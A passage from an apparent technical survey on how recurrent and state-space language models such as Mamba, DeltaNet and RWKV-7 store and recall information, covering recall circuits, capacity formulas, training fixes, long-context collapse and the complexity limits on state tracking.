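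With the right learning rate, Mamba solved MQAR on texts much longer than its width. A single layer of width 64 was enough for 16 pairs in 256 tokens. Tuning didn't remove every difference, and Hyena in particular still did much worse than a transformer at small widths.

The same problem affected copying. A Mamba model with 12 layers of width 1,024 scored 0%. Doubling the number of layers raised the score to 16%, while widening the 12 layers to 1,408 raised it to 100%. Both larger models had 150 million parameters. At Mamba's usual settings, the deep model's state has about 786,000 entries in total and the wide model's about 541,000, so a lack of room does not easily explain the deep model's much lower score. However, the wide model has more state in each layer, which may have made the task easier to learn.

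Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that transformers and state-space models differ mainly in how well they train, and less in what they can express. That seems right for tests of this size. Their hardest setting has 64 pairs, whose values take at most 832 bits to store, while even one Mamba layer of width 64 has a state of about 33,000 bits at 16 bits per entry. A fixed state can still hold only so much, but that limit matters only for much longer lists.

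DeltaNet was the only recurrent design tested that was about as robust to the learning rate as a transformer. To explain this, the researchers hypothesize that Mamba's decay, which DeltaNet lacks, makes the training signal from early tokens very weak by shrinking their influence at every step.

### The circuit for recall

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out the algorithm that a small Mamba model learns for this task. They trained one layer on texts of 64 tokens containing 16 pairs, then retrained it after removing each part. Accuracy stayed at 1.00 when they removed the decay of the old state, the output gate or the activation function, and when they shortened the convolution from four tokens to two. It fell to 0.06 when they removed the convolution altogether.

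What remains just before that last step is plain linear attention behind a two-token convolution. In the text "A 4 B 3 … A", it works as follows:

1. The convolution puts each token together with the one before it. At the position of "4", the layer therefore has both "A" and "4".
2. The layer compresses the previous token, "A", into a short vector and uses it as the key.
3. It multiplies the pair by this key and adds the result to the state, which stores "4" under "A".
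4. When "A" comes up again, the layer compresses it in the same way and uses it as the query. The query's dot product is close to one with the key for "A" and close to zero with the other keys, so the layer's output is close to the vector for "4".

The final score of 0.06 is what a model gets by guessing among the 16 values in the text. Without the convolution, each thing the layer writes to the state depends on only one token. Without decay, the layer adds these writes together, and their sum is the same in any order. With both removed, the state records which tokens occurred but not which value followed which key.

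Compression makes the circuit practical. If every token had its own coordinate, all keys would be orthogonal and recall would be perfect, but a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens would need a state of about 2 million entries. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that much shorter vectors can be nearly orthogonal. To keep every dot product within $\varepsilon$ of its original value, $V$ vectors need only on the order of $\ln V/\varepsilon^2$ coordinates. A random projection usually achieves this, and trained projections work at least as well.

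Many sets of weights can carry out the same computation, because one matrix can rotate the vectors and the next can rotate them back. To check that trained models use this circuit, Koren and colleagues therefore multiplied together all the matrices between input tokens and output tokens, which cancels such rotations. In trained linear models, the products had almost exactly the predicted structure. The current token interacted only with the earlier half of each stored pair, and the output came only from the later half.

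The text "A 4 B 3" contains two intended pairs, "A 4" and "B 3", and an accidental one, "4 B". The layer writes all three to the state. The trained models learned to represent keys and values in orthogonal directions, an improvement the basic design lacks, so accidental pairs added almost nothing to the answer.

### Does Mamba need the convolution?

Okpekpe and Orvieto got a very different result, with their one-layer Mamba still scoring 98% after they removed the convolution. One likely reason is that their model kept its decay. Decay gives later tokens more weight in the state than earlier ones, so the state depends on order, and a model could learn to use this.

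Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested the convolution separately from other parts in tiny models with 1,024 state entries and about 29,000 parameters. The text contained 32 pairs:

| Recurrent layer | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, same learning rate for all | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Gated DeltaNet, best learning rate | 0.87 | 0.999 |
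| Mamba-2, same learning rate for all | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Mamba-2, best learning rate | 0.17 | Not reported |

Tuning restored most of the recall that Gated DeltaNet lost without the convolution. It made almost no difference for Mamba-2, even though this layer kept its decay, so decay and tuning can't fully account for the 98%. Model size may matter too, since these models were very small for the number of pairs. The safest reading is that the convolution makes recall much easier to learn, and that only the stripped-down linear layer has been shown to depend on it completely.

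In the same experiments, Boesch and Wee measured how much a correction like the delta rule helps in trained models. They compared a layer from RWKV-7, a later recurrent design whose update removes old content in the direction of a key, with a version that only decays it. Without a convolution, accuracy on 32 pairs was 0.65 with the removal step and 0.39 without it. With a convolution, the figures were 0.992 and 0.958. Comparisons between recurrent designs can therefore be misleading if only one of them has a convolution.

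### The state as a hash table

Koren and colleagues compare the state to a hash table, which computes from each key the address where its value is stored. Mamba's compressed key serves as this address. An ordinary hash table keeps its items in separate slots and has a way to resolve collisions when two keys lead to the same slot. In Mamba's state, each key-value pair spreads over all the entries, so it collides slightly with every other pair.

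When a key gets a new value, an ordinary hash table overwrites the old one. One-layer linear models add the new value on top of the old ones instead. As a result, in an experiment where each key appeared several times with different values and the model had to return the latest, they did no better than picking one of the key's values at random. Two-layer models with the same total state size could solve the task. According to the paper, the first layer reads the stored value and the second writes the difference between the new value and the old, so together they in effect learned the delta rule.

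### Turning the state back into a list of pairs

The entries of the state look like random numbers, even in a model that recalls every pair. Koren and colleagues made them readable by multiplying the state by two matrices built from the model's own weights. One contains the query that the layer would compute for each token in the vocabulary, and the other turns the layer's output into a score for each token.

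The procedure amounts to querying the model with every token in its vocabulary at once and recording all the scores. The result is a table with one column for every possible key and one row for every possible value. In an ideal table, the entry for each stored pair is one and every other entry is zero. The tables recovered from trained models looked very similar, with high numbers at the stored pairs and low-level noise elsewhere.

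This evidence is useful for inspecting a model because it requires no separately trained probe and no guess about which pairs to look for. The noise in the table is the same interference that affects the model's recall, so the model generally can't reliably recall a pair that doesn't stand out in the table.

However, the procedure needs the weights of the embedding, the projections and the convolution, so a saved state is unreadable without the model that produced it. The demonstration also used a simplified linear model with one layer, trained on random pairs, in which two fixed matrices can translate between the state and the vocabulary. In a full language model, most layers receive the output of earlier layers, which depends on the surrounding text and has passed through nonlinear steps, so no fixed pair of matrices could translate all of it exactly.

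### A formula for recall accuracy

The circuit is simple enough that we can predict how often interference will produce a wrong answer. Let $V$ be the vocabulary size, $N_f$ the number of pairs, $D$ the model width and $N$ the number of state entries per channel. (The copying proof used $N$ and $D$ for other quantities.) The simplified layer has $2D$ channels, so its state size is $S = 2ND$.

The correct token gets a score of about one, plus noise. Two compressed keys have a random overlap with variance $1/N$, and two compressed values have one with variance $1/D$. A stored pair that doesn't match the query has to pass through both overlaps, so it adds noise with variance $1/(ND)$. The matching pair adds noise with variance $1/D$, because its value overlaps slightly with other tokens. In total, the variance is

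$$\sigma^2 = \frac{N_f}{ND} + \frac{1}{D} = \frac{N_f + N}{ND}$$

The answer is right if the correct token scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary. Among $V$ random scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln V}$. The probability that the correct token beats it is approximately

$$p \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{aN_f + N}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right)$$

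where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The constant $a$ is 1 when there is one query. For MQAR it is about 5/4, because the random filler between queries forms some extra pairs.

With a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, 16 pairs and $a = 1$, setting $N = 16$ and $D = 32$ gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. The strongest wrong token typically scores about 0.93, almost as high as the correct one, and the predicted accuracy is only 0.61. With $N = 32$ and $D = 64$, the strongest wrong token scores about 0.57, and the predicted accuracy rises to 0.998. This larger state has 4,096 entries, four times the 1,024 in the smaller one.

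Adding more pairs to the larger state gives these predictions:

| Pairs in the text | State entries per pair | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 0.998 |
| 32 | 128 | 0.97 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.81 |
| 128 | 32 | 0.44 |
| 256 | 16 | 0.15 |

Each new pair makes every lookup a little less reliable, including lookups of the earliest pairs, so there is no point at which the state suddenly becomes full. The circuit also doesn't store pairs especially compactly, given that Lindqvist and Orvieto's copying layers needed only about 30 entries per token, although on a different task.

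Enlarging the vocabulary lowers the predicted accuracy much less than adding pairs does. With 16 pairs in the larger state, increasing the vocabulary from 1,024 to 50,000 tokens lowers it only from 0.998 to 0.97.

Trained linear models followed the formula closely over a range of widths and state sizes. The fit was looser in tests with vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens and texts of up to 4,000 tokens. Accuracy fell 1.2 to 1.6 times as steeply with vocabulary size as the formula predicts, measured on the scale inside $\Phi$. Koren and colleagues reported the best of several training runs at each size because they wanted to know whether a solution existed. Mamba is sensitive to training, so a typical run may do worse.

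The formula extends to several layers if $N$ is multiplied by the number of layers. In one test, a single layer with $N = 12$, two layers with $N = 6$, three with $N = 4$ and four with $N = 3$ all reached an accuracy of about 0.38. Splitting a layer into heads helped only when each head had its own keys and queries. Mamba-2's heads share them, so by this analysis they recall no more than a single head of the same total size.

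### The lower bound and full Mamba

The formula implies that $ND$ has to grow in proportion to $N_f \log V$. Koren and colleagues proved that no recurrent model can avoid this growth. If a state has $S$ entries of $b$ bits each and the model answers with an error rate of at most $\delta$, then

$$bS \ge (1 - \delta)\, N_f \log_2 \frac{V}{2} - 1$$

(Half of the vocabulary serves as values, which gives the $V/2$.) The argument resembles the one Wen and colleagues used for chain of thought, except that the questions are about keys instead of positions.

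The bound and the formula grow in the same way, but they give different numbers. With 16 pairs and a vocabulary of 1,024, the values amount to 144 bits, which would fit into nine 16-bit entries. The circuit needs 4,096 entries, about 450 times as many, to reach an accuracy of 0.998. Half of them are wasted because the layer stores both tokens of each pair and the output uses only the second. Most of the remaining difference comes from storing everything as one sum and reading it with a dot product.

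The lower bound assumes nothing about the update rule, so it applies to full Mamba as well, but the accuracy formula was derived only for the simplified linear model. When Koren and colleagues trained full one-layer Mamba models on MQAR, the results followed the same curve only after they lowered $a$ from 5/4 to about 5/8, a value they chose to fit the data. The lower value suggests that the gates and nonlinear steps roughly halve the interference from other pairs without removing it, but nobody has derived this from the way full Mamba works.

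Evidence from pretrained language models is weaker still. The same researchers gave Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters lists that paired random eight-letter keys with five-digit numbers, and asked for one of the numbers. Accuracy fell as the lists got longer, and the largest model did best, as the theory suggests. But among the three smaller models, accuracy did not consistently increase with model size, even though state size did.

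## Whether the state runs out of room or is filled badly

Recall may fail because a text contains more than the state can hold. It can also fail when the state has enough room, if the model stores the wrong information or stores the right information too weakly. If lack of room were the only problem, a larger state would always improve recall, but the pretrained Mamba-2 models that Koren and colleagues tested did not consistently show this. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring both how much a state can hold after training devoted to recall and how much of that capacity a language model uses after ordinary training.

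### What one layer can hold

Lindqvist and Orvieto took both measurements on the same kinds of layer. For the first, they trained single layers on MQAR with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Plain linear attention and DeltaNet retrieved about $S/32$ pairs, where $S$ is the number of entries in the layer's state. For linear attention, they also varied the parameter count from 0.27 million to 4.4 million and the number of heads from 1 to 16 while holding the state size fixed. Most of these models stayed close to $S/32$. With a vocabulary four times as large, the figure fell only to $S/36$, which fits the recall law of Koren and colleagues.

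One layer of their language models has a state of 131,072 entries, so it should retrieve about $S/36$, or 3,600, pairs. To test this, they trained single layers of that size on longer and longer lists, ending with 4,096 pairs in about 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 of the pairs and plain linear attention 3,018.

Copying separated the designs more clearly. Layers with the same 131,072 entries had to reproduce 4,096 random tokens:

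| Layer | Tokens copied correctly |
|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | 91.4% |
| DeltaNet | 90.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 88.0% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 48.5% |

Kimi Delta Attention did worst because of its gates. In 44% of its channels, the trained forget gates erased nearly everything at each step, which left the layer with little more than half of its nominal memory. Gated DeltaNet has one gate per head, and its gates learned to keep content almost indefinitely. Switching off the decay in Kimi Delta Attention after training reduced accuracy to 0.4%, because the rest of the layer had come to rely on the decay.

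### What a language model uses

For the second measurement, Lindqvist and Orvieto trained language models with about 340 million parameters on 4,096-token texts from educational web pages. They then gave a DeltaNet model and a transformer a passage to copy. At each step the test supplied the correct preceding tokens, so a model could guess some of the next tokens from the wording alone. DeltaNet got about 50% of the tokens right without having seen the passage.

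After reading a passage of 2,048 tokens, the transformer copied 95.4% of them correctly and DeltaNet 56%. With a passage of 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet was back near 50%, so reading the passage had helped it very little. (The transformer fell to 33% there, because the passage and its copy together exceeded its training length.)

A full state can't explain the 56%. Judging by how much single layers can copy, one of this model's 20 layers has room for about 4,400 random tokens. Fine-tuning also raised the model's accuracy to 99.8% without adding state entries. After more training on longer passages, the same model copied 16,384 tokens with 98% accuracy.

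Learning this does little to lower a model's loss on ordinary text. Only 1.7% of the tokens in Lindqvist and Orvieto's data were predictable by recall, as *Zoology* defines it, against 6.4% in the data that *Zoology* used. The recurrent models lagged the transformer most on recall tokens whose earlier occurrence was at least 512 tokens back, where their loss was 0.33 to 0.56 nats higher. (A nat is a unit of prediction error, and one extra nat means that the model gave the correct token a probability 2.7 times lower.) But these tokens made up only 0.3% of the text, so closing the gap completely would lower a model's average loss by about 0.001 nats, out of roughly 2.4.

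### Changing the training instead of the state

Lindqvist and Orvieto tried two ways to make recall matter more during training. One of them, sentence repetition, copies earlier passages, averaging about 64 tokens, and inserts them later in the same text. With a target of 10% copied tokens, the share of recall tokens rises from 1.7% to 2.9%.

The other method, Thresholded LongCE, gives extra weight to tokens that depend on distant text. The model predicts every token twice, once from the full text and once from a window of at most 512 tokens. Let $r$ be the probability of the correct token given the full text, divided by its probability given the short window. The token's weight in training is then

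$$w = \begin{cases} \min(r,\, 5) & \text{if } r > e \approx 2.72 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 5% from the short window and 20% from the full text, the token gets a weight of four. Tokens with fewer than 128 tokens of context in the short window keep a weight of one. The rule can only strengthen recall that has already begun to develop, because a distant cue that the model can't yet use doesn't raise $r$.

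In most runs, they applied these changes only during the last 20% of training. The table gives the results for Kimi Delta Attention, the strongest of the four recurrent designs overall, and for the transformer. Perplexity is the average over two standard test sets of ordinary text.

| Model and training | Extracting facts from documents | Answering questions about a text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
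| Kimi Delta Attention, ordinary training | 21.0% | 30.2% | 27.8 |
| With sentence repetition | 31.1% | 30.7% | 28.2 |
| With reweighting | 29.5% | 35.2% | 29.2 |
| With both | 39.1% | 35.1% | 29.7 |
| With both from the start | 48.9% | 36.2% | 29.6 |
| Transformer, ordinary training | 52.1% | 29.3% | 30.7 |
| Transformer with both | 65.4% | 36.1% | 32.8 |

Across all four recurrent designs, the two changes together added 18.5 percentage points in document extraction and 5.2 in question answering. They also raised perplexity by 2.0, or about 7%, so the models became somewhat worse at predicting text in general. Using both changes from the start of training improved extraction much further without raising perplexity.

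The transformer benefited as well. On recall tokens from at least 512 tokens back, all four recurrent designs trained with both changes beat the ordinarily trained transformer, but a transformer trained with both changes beat all four. The gains were also uneven. On a test of finding a number hidden in natural text, Kimi Delta Attention trained with both changes from the start scored 99% at 2,000 tokens, 40% at 4,000 and 97% at 8,000. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences in the table may be chance.

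### When the question comes first

In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) ran Jelassi and colleagues' phone-book test on Mamba, Mamba-2 and transformer models with about 8 billion parameters each and the same training data. The transformer was almost perfect up to its training length of 4,096 tokens. Both Mamba models began to make mistakes at around 500 tokens, and Mamba-2 still did so after training on three times as much text. The researchers call the pattern of errors "fuzzy memory". The wrong numbers usually had several digits in the right places, so the state had evidently kept an imprecise trace of the entries.

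They also reversed the test by giving the name to look up before the phone book. The Mamba-2 model then has to keep only one ten-digit number, or about 33 bits, in a state with 58.7 million entries. Accuracy improved, but it still fell as the phone book grew, even at lengths well within the training length.

*Beyond State Capacity* examines this failure in two Mamba-2 models, Codestral-Mamba and the NVIDIA model from Waleffe and colleagues. The researchers compared prompts that were identical except that one had the word "target" before the requested entry to mark it as relevant. On long phone books, the added word more than doubled the NVIDIA model's accuracy.

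The flag could have helped the model store the number or read it out later. To find out which, the researchers replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained a linear probe on each layer's state to identify the requested person's profession. With the flag, the probes did better and succeeded at earlier layers, so the flag changed what the layers stored. It also made the selection gates differ more between the requested number and the other numbers, again starting at earlier layers.

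To test whether the gates cause the failure or only correlate with it, the researchers changed the gates directly. Both models split a phone number into ten tokens, one per digit. The researchers recorded the gate values at the ten digits of the requested number in the flagged prompt, then ran the unflagged prompt with these values in place of its own. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the flagged prompt. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on the flagged prompt to the unflagged level. Multiplying the ten gates by a large enough constant made retrieval almost perfect, and multiplying them by a small enough constant brought accuracy close to zero.

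The model's own gates are inadequate because each one depends only on the current token's residual stream. At the digits of the requested number, a gate can't respond to the right entry until that stream contains the information that it is the right one. The request is far back in the text, so lower layers have to retrieve it from their states and pass it up. With the flag, a probe could pick out the requested entry from the residual stream after one or two layers, but without it, the probe's accuracy took nearly ten layers to level off. The gates fully separated the requested entry from the rest later still, after roughly ten layers.

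For some layers this is too late. When the researchers patched the gates of the first layer, then the first two, and so on, most of the gain came from the early and middle layers. In some of these, the residual stream already marked the right entry clearly, but the gates didn't reflect it. Patching the whole residual stream at the ten digits, instead of only the gates, gave a similar pattern, which suggests that the gates were the main problem in these layers.

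This is strong evidence that a lack of room did not cause most of these errors, at least in the two models tested. The scaling experiment used the correct answer's position, which the model would have to find for itself, so it doesn't provide a fix. Accuracy also declined on longer phone books when the flag was present, though more slowly, so late relevance isn't the whole explanation.

### Whether models can learn to use a cue

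The delay might arise because the model computes its gates from one token at a time, or because its training text seldom rewards this kind of selection. Park and Yang (2026), in *When Less Memory Helps*, found evidence that training matters a great deal. They gave language models a list of short fictional biographies, which could be preceded by a cue naming the person to remember, and asked for one detail about one person.

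With 16 biographies, the cue changed recall by only a few percentage points in models of about 1.4 billion parameters, including DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and two hybrids. These models recalled only 5–10% of the details without a cue, which left ample room for improvement. The exception was RWKV-7, whose largest version, with 13.3 billion parameters, gained up to 52 points from a cue. The gain came mainly from matching words, since the person's exact name helped but initials or a decade of birth did not. In one comparison, an instruction to remember a person raised recall by 46 points, and an instruction to ignore the same person raised it by 35.

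Park and Yang then fine-tuned the models on 12,000 examples. With 256 biographies, RWKV-7's recall with a cue rose from 8% to 97%. Gated DeltaNet reached 84–93% with a cue, while its recall without one stayed at 12–17%. The cue still worked mostly through matching words, since even an instruction to ignore a person raised Gated DeltaNet's recall of that person by 58 points. The experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning changed what these models stored or only how they answered.

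The mechanism was clearer in small models trained from scratch on random keys and values. When Park and Yang moved only the first layer's state from a run with a cue into a run without one, recall rose to the level of the cued run. Moving the other layers' states did not have this effect. The first layer held the cue, and the layers above used it to select what to store. The Mamba-2 models made this selection too late, but a recurrent model can therefore learn to make it in time. However, RWKV-7 has a different update rule from Mamba-2, and Gated DeltaNet learned the same task only with a gentler or longer training schedule.

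### Texts longer than the training length

Recurrent models can also break down suddenly on texts longer than those they were trained on. *Stuffed Mamba* examines this in Mamba-2 models trained on texts of 8,000 tokens. The models had to return a five-digit number hidden in a long, repetitive text. All but the smallest were almost perfect up to 8,000 tokens, but beyond 16,000 every model did badly or failed completely.

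These models lost recent numbers as well as old ones. If the state were only losing old content, the models could still recall a number from a few tokens earlier. The paper's original title used the term "state collapse".

The researchers attribute the collapse to a failure to forget. In one layer of the 370-million-parameter model, three of the eight heads they plotted still retained more than 99.7% of the first token's original strength after 8,000 tokens. Retaining old tokens does little harm within the training length, but the interference keeps growing in longer texts. The mean and variance of the entries in some heads also changed sharply once the text passed the training length, mostly because of a few channels with extreme values.

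The most direct test removed old content from the state without retraining the model. A Mamba-2 state is a weighted sum over past tokens, so one can subtract everything older than the last $r$ tokens exactly:

$$h_t^{(r)} = h_t - \alpha\, h_{t-r}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the product of the keep factors over the last $r$ tokens. The subtraction reduced the collapse. Multiplying every keep factor by 0.9999 and every $B_t$ by 0.75 also reduced it, but made predictions on short texts worse. An older method that shrinks the selection gate helped too, which complicates the explanation, because a smaller gate keeps more of the old state. The last two methods may both help by writing new tokens more weakly, so the subtraction is the best evidence that too much old content causes the collapse.

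The researchers trained a 370-million-parameter model on texts of 512 tokens. Early versions could find numbers in longer texts, but as training continued, the model improved within 512 tokens and got worse beyond them. With a large state and short texts, keeping everything was the better strategy. Models learned to forget only when their training texts exceeded a certain length, which rose by about 5,200 tokens for every million state entries in the whole model. For the 370-million-parameter model, which has 12.6 million entries, the researchers' formula gives a length of about 60,000 tokens.

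*Stuffed Mamba* interprets this length as the point where the text exceeds the state's capacity, but at Lindqvist and Orvieto's copying rate of one token per 30 entries, 12.6 million entries would hold about 420,000 random tokens. The comparison is rough because they trained their layers only for copying, but it suggests that the threshold is where keeping everything starts to hurt prediction, well before the state is full. After training on longer texts, the 370-million-parameter model found the hidden number with almost perfect accuracy in texts of 256,000 tokens. The surrounding text was repetitive, so the task depended more on forgetting that text than on having a large memory.

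Other researchers attribute failures on long texts to the opposite fault. According to *Beyond State Capacity*, Ben-Kish and colleagues trace these failures to a limited effective range that depends on the training length, and Ye and colleagues trace them to decay in the channels that carry long-range information. This kind of explanation is compatible with the earlier one, because different heads and channels of a model can forget at very different rates. In Kimi Delta Attention's copying layer, some channels erased almost everything immediately, while others kept almost everything for 4,096 tokens.

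### Four pairs and a wall of distractors

The models in *Stuffed Mamba* handled texts up to their training length, but Boesch and Wee found small models that failed completely on texts within their training length. They tested two-layer versions of Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 on text containing four key-value pairs, then distractors in the same format, and finally one of the keys. The models had to return the matching value.

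In Boesch and Wee's earlier tests without the distractors, single layers of all three designs recalled eight pairs perfectly. With the distractors, all 45 training runs ended at chance accuracy, about 2%, whether the texts were 64, 128 or 256 tokens long. If decay had erased the pairs, shorter texts should have been easier. A state that had held eight pairs should also have had room for four. A two-layer attention model scored 100% at every length.

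Boesch and Wee call this an interference wall. In their account, the model has to learn to store the pairs and ignore the distractors, but one answer at the end of each text gives it too little to learn from. They tested this by changing only the training. They varied the distance between the pairs and the question at random, starting from zero, instead of always using the maximum. With this curriculum, a Gated DeltaNet model's score on the original test rose from 2.1% to 100%.

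Success still depended on the random starting point. The curriculum worked in 7 of 10 runs. Asking four questions per text without varying the distance worked in only 1 of 10. Longer texts needed a more careful schedule:

| Text length | Schedule for the distance | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | Random from the start | 0 of 9 |
| 256 tokens | Maximum grows steadily | 4 of 5 |
| 512 tokens | Maximum grows steadily | 0 of 6 |
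| 512 tokens | Maximum grows only while accuracy stays above 60% | 6 of 6 |

These results show that the limit came from training, since the architecture never changed. They are weaker evidence about interference, because Boesch and Wee didn't examine the states of the failed models. Those models may never have learned to store the pairs, in which case the distractors had nothing to overwrite.

The models were also tiny, though Boesch and Wee report that in a companion study the same kind of schedule worked on language models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters that had been converted from transformers. Every model that solved the task still performed at chance on tokens outside the set used in training. Those models learned to recall particular symbols, which is much narrower than a general ability to look things up.

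### When a smaller state does better

If a large state lets a model perform well without learning to forget, a smaller one might make it learn to. Park and Yang saw this in their small RWKV-7 models. With 128 random records, a cue raised recall by 77 percentage points in a model of width 128, by 28 points at width 256 and by almost nothing at width 512, where the state could still hold most of the records. The widest model hardly learned to use the cue when it trained on lists of up to 512 records, but after training on lists of up to 1,024, it gained as much as 79 points from the cue.

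They also found a benefit beyond recall. They listed some of the pixels of a handwritten digit in random order, trained models only to repeat the values of listed pixels, and then asked about pixels that weren't on the list. RWKV-7 got 86% of these right and a transformer got 50%, which is chance on their measure. The transformer could solve the training task by looking up each pixel in its cache. RWKV-7 recalled listed pixels slightly less accurately, at 97% against 100%, but had learned enough about the shapes of digits to predict most of the unlisted ones.

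In a similar task with letter shapes, RWKV-7 models with the smallest states (256 and 512 entries) filled in missing points best and were the only ones to beat a simple average of nearby known points. They did well only when the input didn't specify in advance which point they would have to report. With a precise cue, they did much worse, since the model could store the one relevant point and ignore the letter.

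A transformer with room for only 288 tokens in its cache also filled in the letters much better than one with a full cache, so the advantage isn't unique to recurrence. Park and Yang describe these experiments as an existence result, and the digit comparison used one training run per design. The state can only compress data that has regularities, so compression wouldn't help with a list of random phone numbers.

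### Where the room does run out

Trained models do run into the counting limit on long random content. Park and Yang's synthetic lists show this most clearly. After reading 1,024 random records, a four-layer RWKV-7 model with 16,384 state entries recalled 95% of the records that a cue had named and 7.5% of the others. Training on longer lists extended recall with a cue, but recall without one still declined along the same curve. A transformer recalled everything with or without a cue, up to its training length.

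Even the best layers in Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments were already losing pairs at the largest load, where DeltaNet missed 654 of the 4,096 pairs. Accuracy fell smoothly as lists grew, as expected from interference. A better gate can't help by discarding most of the text when the question comes last and any item might be the answer.

Using more of the state also makes the models worse at ordinary text. When the DeltaNet model learned to copy 4,096 tokens almost perfectly, its accuracy at predicting the next token of an unseen passage fell from 49.4% to 22.4%. The milder changes to training raised perplexity by only about 7%, but the recurrent models still did worse than a transformer with the same training.

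Adding a few attention layers avoids most of this trade-off. Waleffe and colleagues built an 8-billion-parameter hybrid in which 4 of 56 layers use attention. After they extended its training to texts of 128,000 tokens, it answered the ordinary phone-book question perfectly even when the phone book was longer than 150,000 tokens. Its cache still grows with the text, though much more slowly than a transformer's.

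## State tracking and the difference between storing and updating

Long lists of random records can exhaust a state's capacity, but a recurrent layer can also fail at tasks that need very little memory. Suppose five balls lie in a row and a text lists swaps, such as positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. At the end, the model has to give the order of the balls. There are 5! = 120 possible orders, so storing the current one takes log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits however long the text is, which fits in a single 16-bit entry of the state.

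Researchers call this kind of task state tracking. It differs from recall because the answer usually doesn't appear in the text. The model has to work it out from all the swaps in sequence. A recurrent layer can do this only if its update rule can turn each arrangement into the next.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives more familiar examples: tracking who holds which coin as people trade, evaluating a program that reassigns its variables, and following a game of chess. The difficulty can depend on how the problem is written. Chess is at least as hard as the five balls when each move is given only as its starting and ending squares, but it may be easier in standard notation, which also identifies the piece.

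### Why Mamba cannot follow five balls

Merrill and colleagues proved that Mamba, with any fixed number of layers, cannot solve the five-ball problem for texts of every length. The proof compares the model with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it measures how many steps have to happen one after another. Two classes of problem matter here:

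- **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits can solve at a constant depth, however long the input is. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a given number of their inputs are 1.
- **NC¹** contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve at a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

In both classes, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length of the input.

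The five-ball problem is in NC¹ because a circuit can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps. The problem is also one of the hardest in NC¹, because any other problem in the class can be converted into it, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains. If constant-depth threshold circuits (TC⁰) could solve it, they could solve everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it, so the result for Mamba assumes that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

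To show that Mamba stays within TC⁰, Merrill and colleagues write the state as a sum over all past tokens:

$$h_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \left(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\right) B_j x_j$$

In Mamba, each $A$ is diagonal, so every state entry has its own keep factor and no entry affects another. The long product in the brackets is therefore a separate multiplication of ordinary numbers for each entry. Threshold circuits can multiply or add a whole list of numbers at constant depth, so they can compute the state at token $t$ without computing the states before it. The total depth stays constant because the model has a fixed number of layers. The same holds for older state-space models, which use one unchanging matrix, because these circuits can also compute the powers of that matrix.

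The argument does not hold when $A$ is a full matrix that changes with the token. A swap of two balls is a 5 × 5 matrix that exchanges two entries of the state, and multiplying a long chain of these matrices is the five-ball problem.

Transformers are also limited to TC⁰, as Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023. Attention layers can fix a hybrid's recall but can't lift this limit, since a fixed number of TC⁰ layers is still in TC⁰. The limit applies to a single pass through the text. A model that writes out the current order as it goes can exceed it, because each written step makes the computation deeper.

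Merrill and colleagues ran experiments on the 60 orders that an even number of swaps can produce, which make an equally hard problem. They measured the fewest layers each model needed to get more than 90% of sequences right. A simple nonlinear recurrent network needed only one layer, as did a linear one with a full, token-dependent matrix. Mamba and transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew, although Mamba never needed more than a transformer. Both also needed extra layers for a 60-condition control problem that constant-depth circuits can solve, so their difficulties in practice go beyond what the theorem predicts.

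### Parity by hand

An even simpler task is parity, which means determining whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The running answer takes a single bit, which flips with every 1. Threshold circuits can solve parity by counting the 1s, so the TC⁰ result doesn't rule out Mamba solving it.

A state with one number is enough to track whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. The state starts at 1, changes sign at every 1 in the string and stays the same at every 0. For the string 1 0 1 1, the state goes through −1, −1, 1 and −1, and the final −1 means that the number of 1s is odd. This works for strings of any length because the state only takes two values.

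Mamba cannot change the sign this way, because its keep factor $e^{\Delta_t A}$ is always positive. Suppose instead that a layer halves its state and adds 1 whenever it reads a 1. On a long run of 1s, the state goes through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 and approaches 2. Rounding soon makes each state identical to the one before, while the correct answer still alternates. With a keep factor of one, the state counts the 1s, but the count eventually becomes too large for the number format to represent exactly. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. The layers that read the count would also have to learn to tell odd numbers from even ones, which is difficult for a neural network.

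Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved that this problem affects a wide range of linear recurrent models. An eigenvalue of a matrix is a number by which the matrix scales some nonzero vector. For a diagonal matrix, the eigenvalues are the numbers on the diagonal. A model with finite precision and finitely many layers can solve parity at every length only if some layer's transition matrix has an eigenvalue that is negative or not a real number. Sarrof and colleagues had already proved this for diagonal matrices like Mamba's. The new proof also covers DeltaNet, whose update multiplies the state by $1 - \beta_t$ in the direction of the current key, with $\beta_t$ between zero and one.

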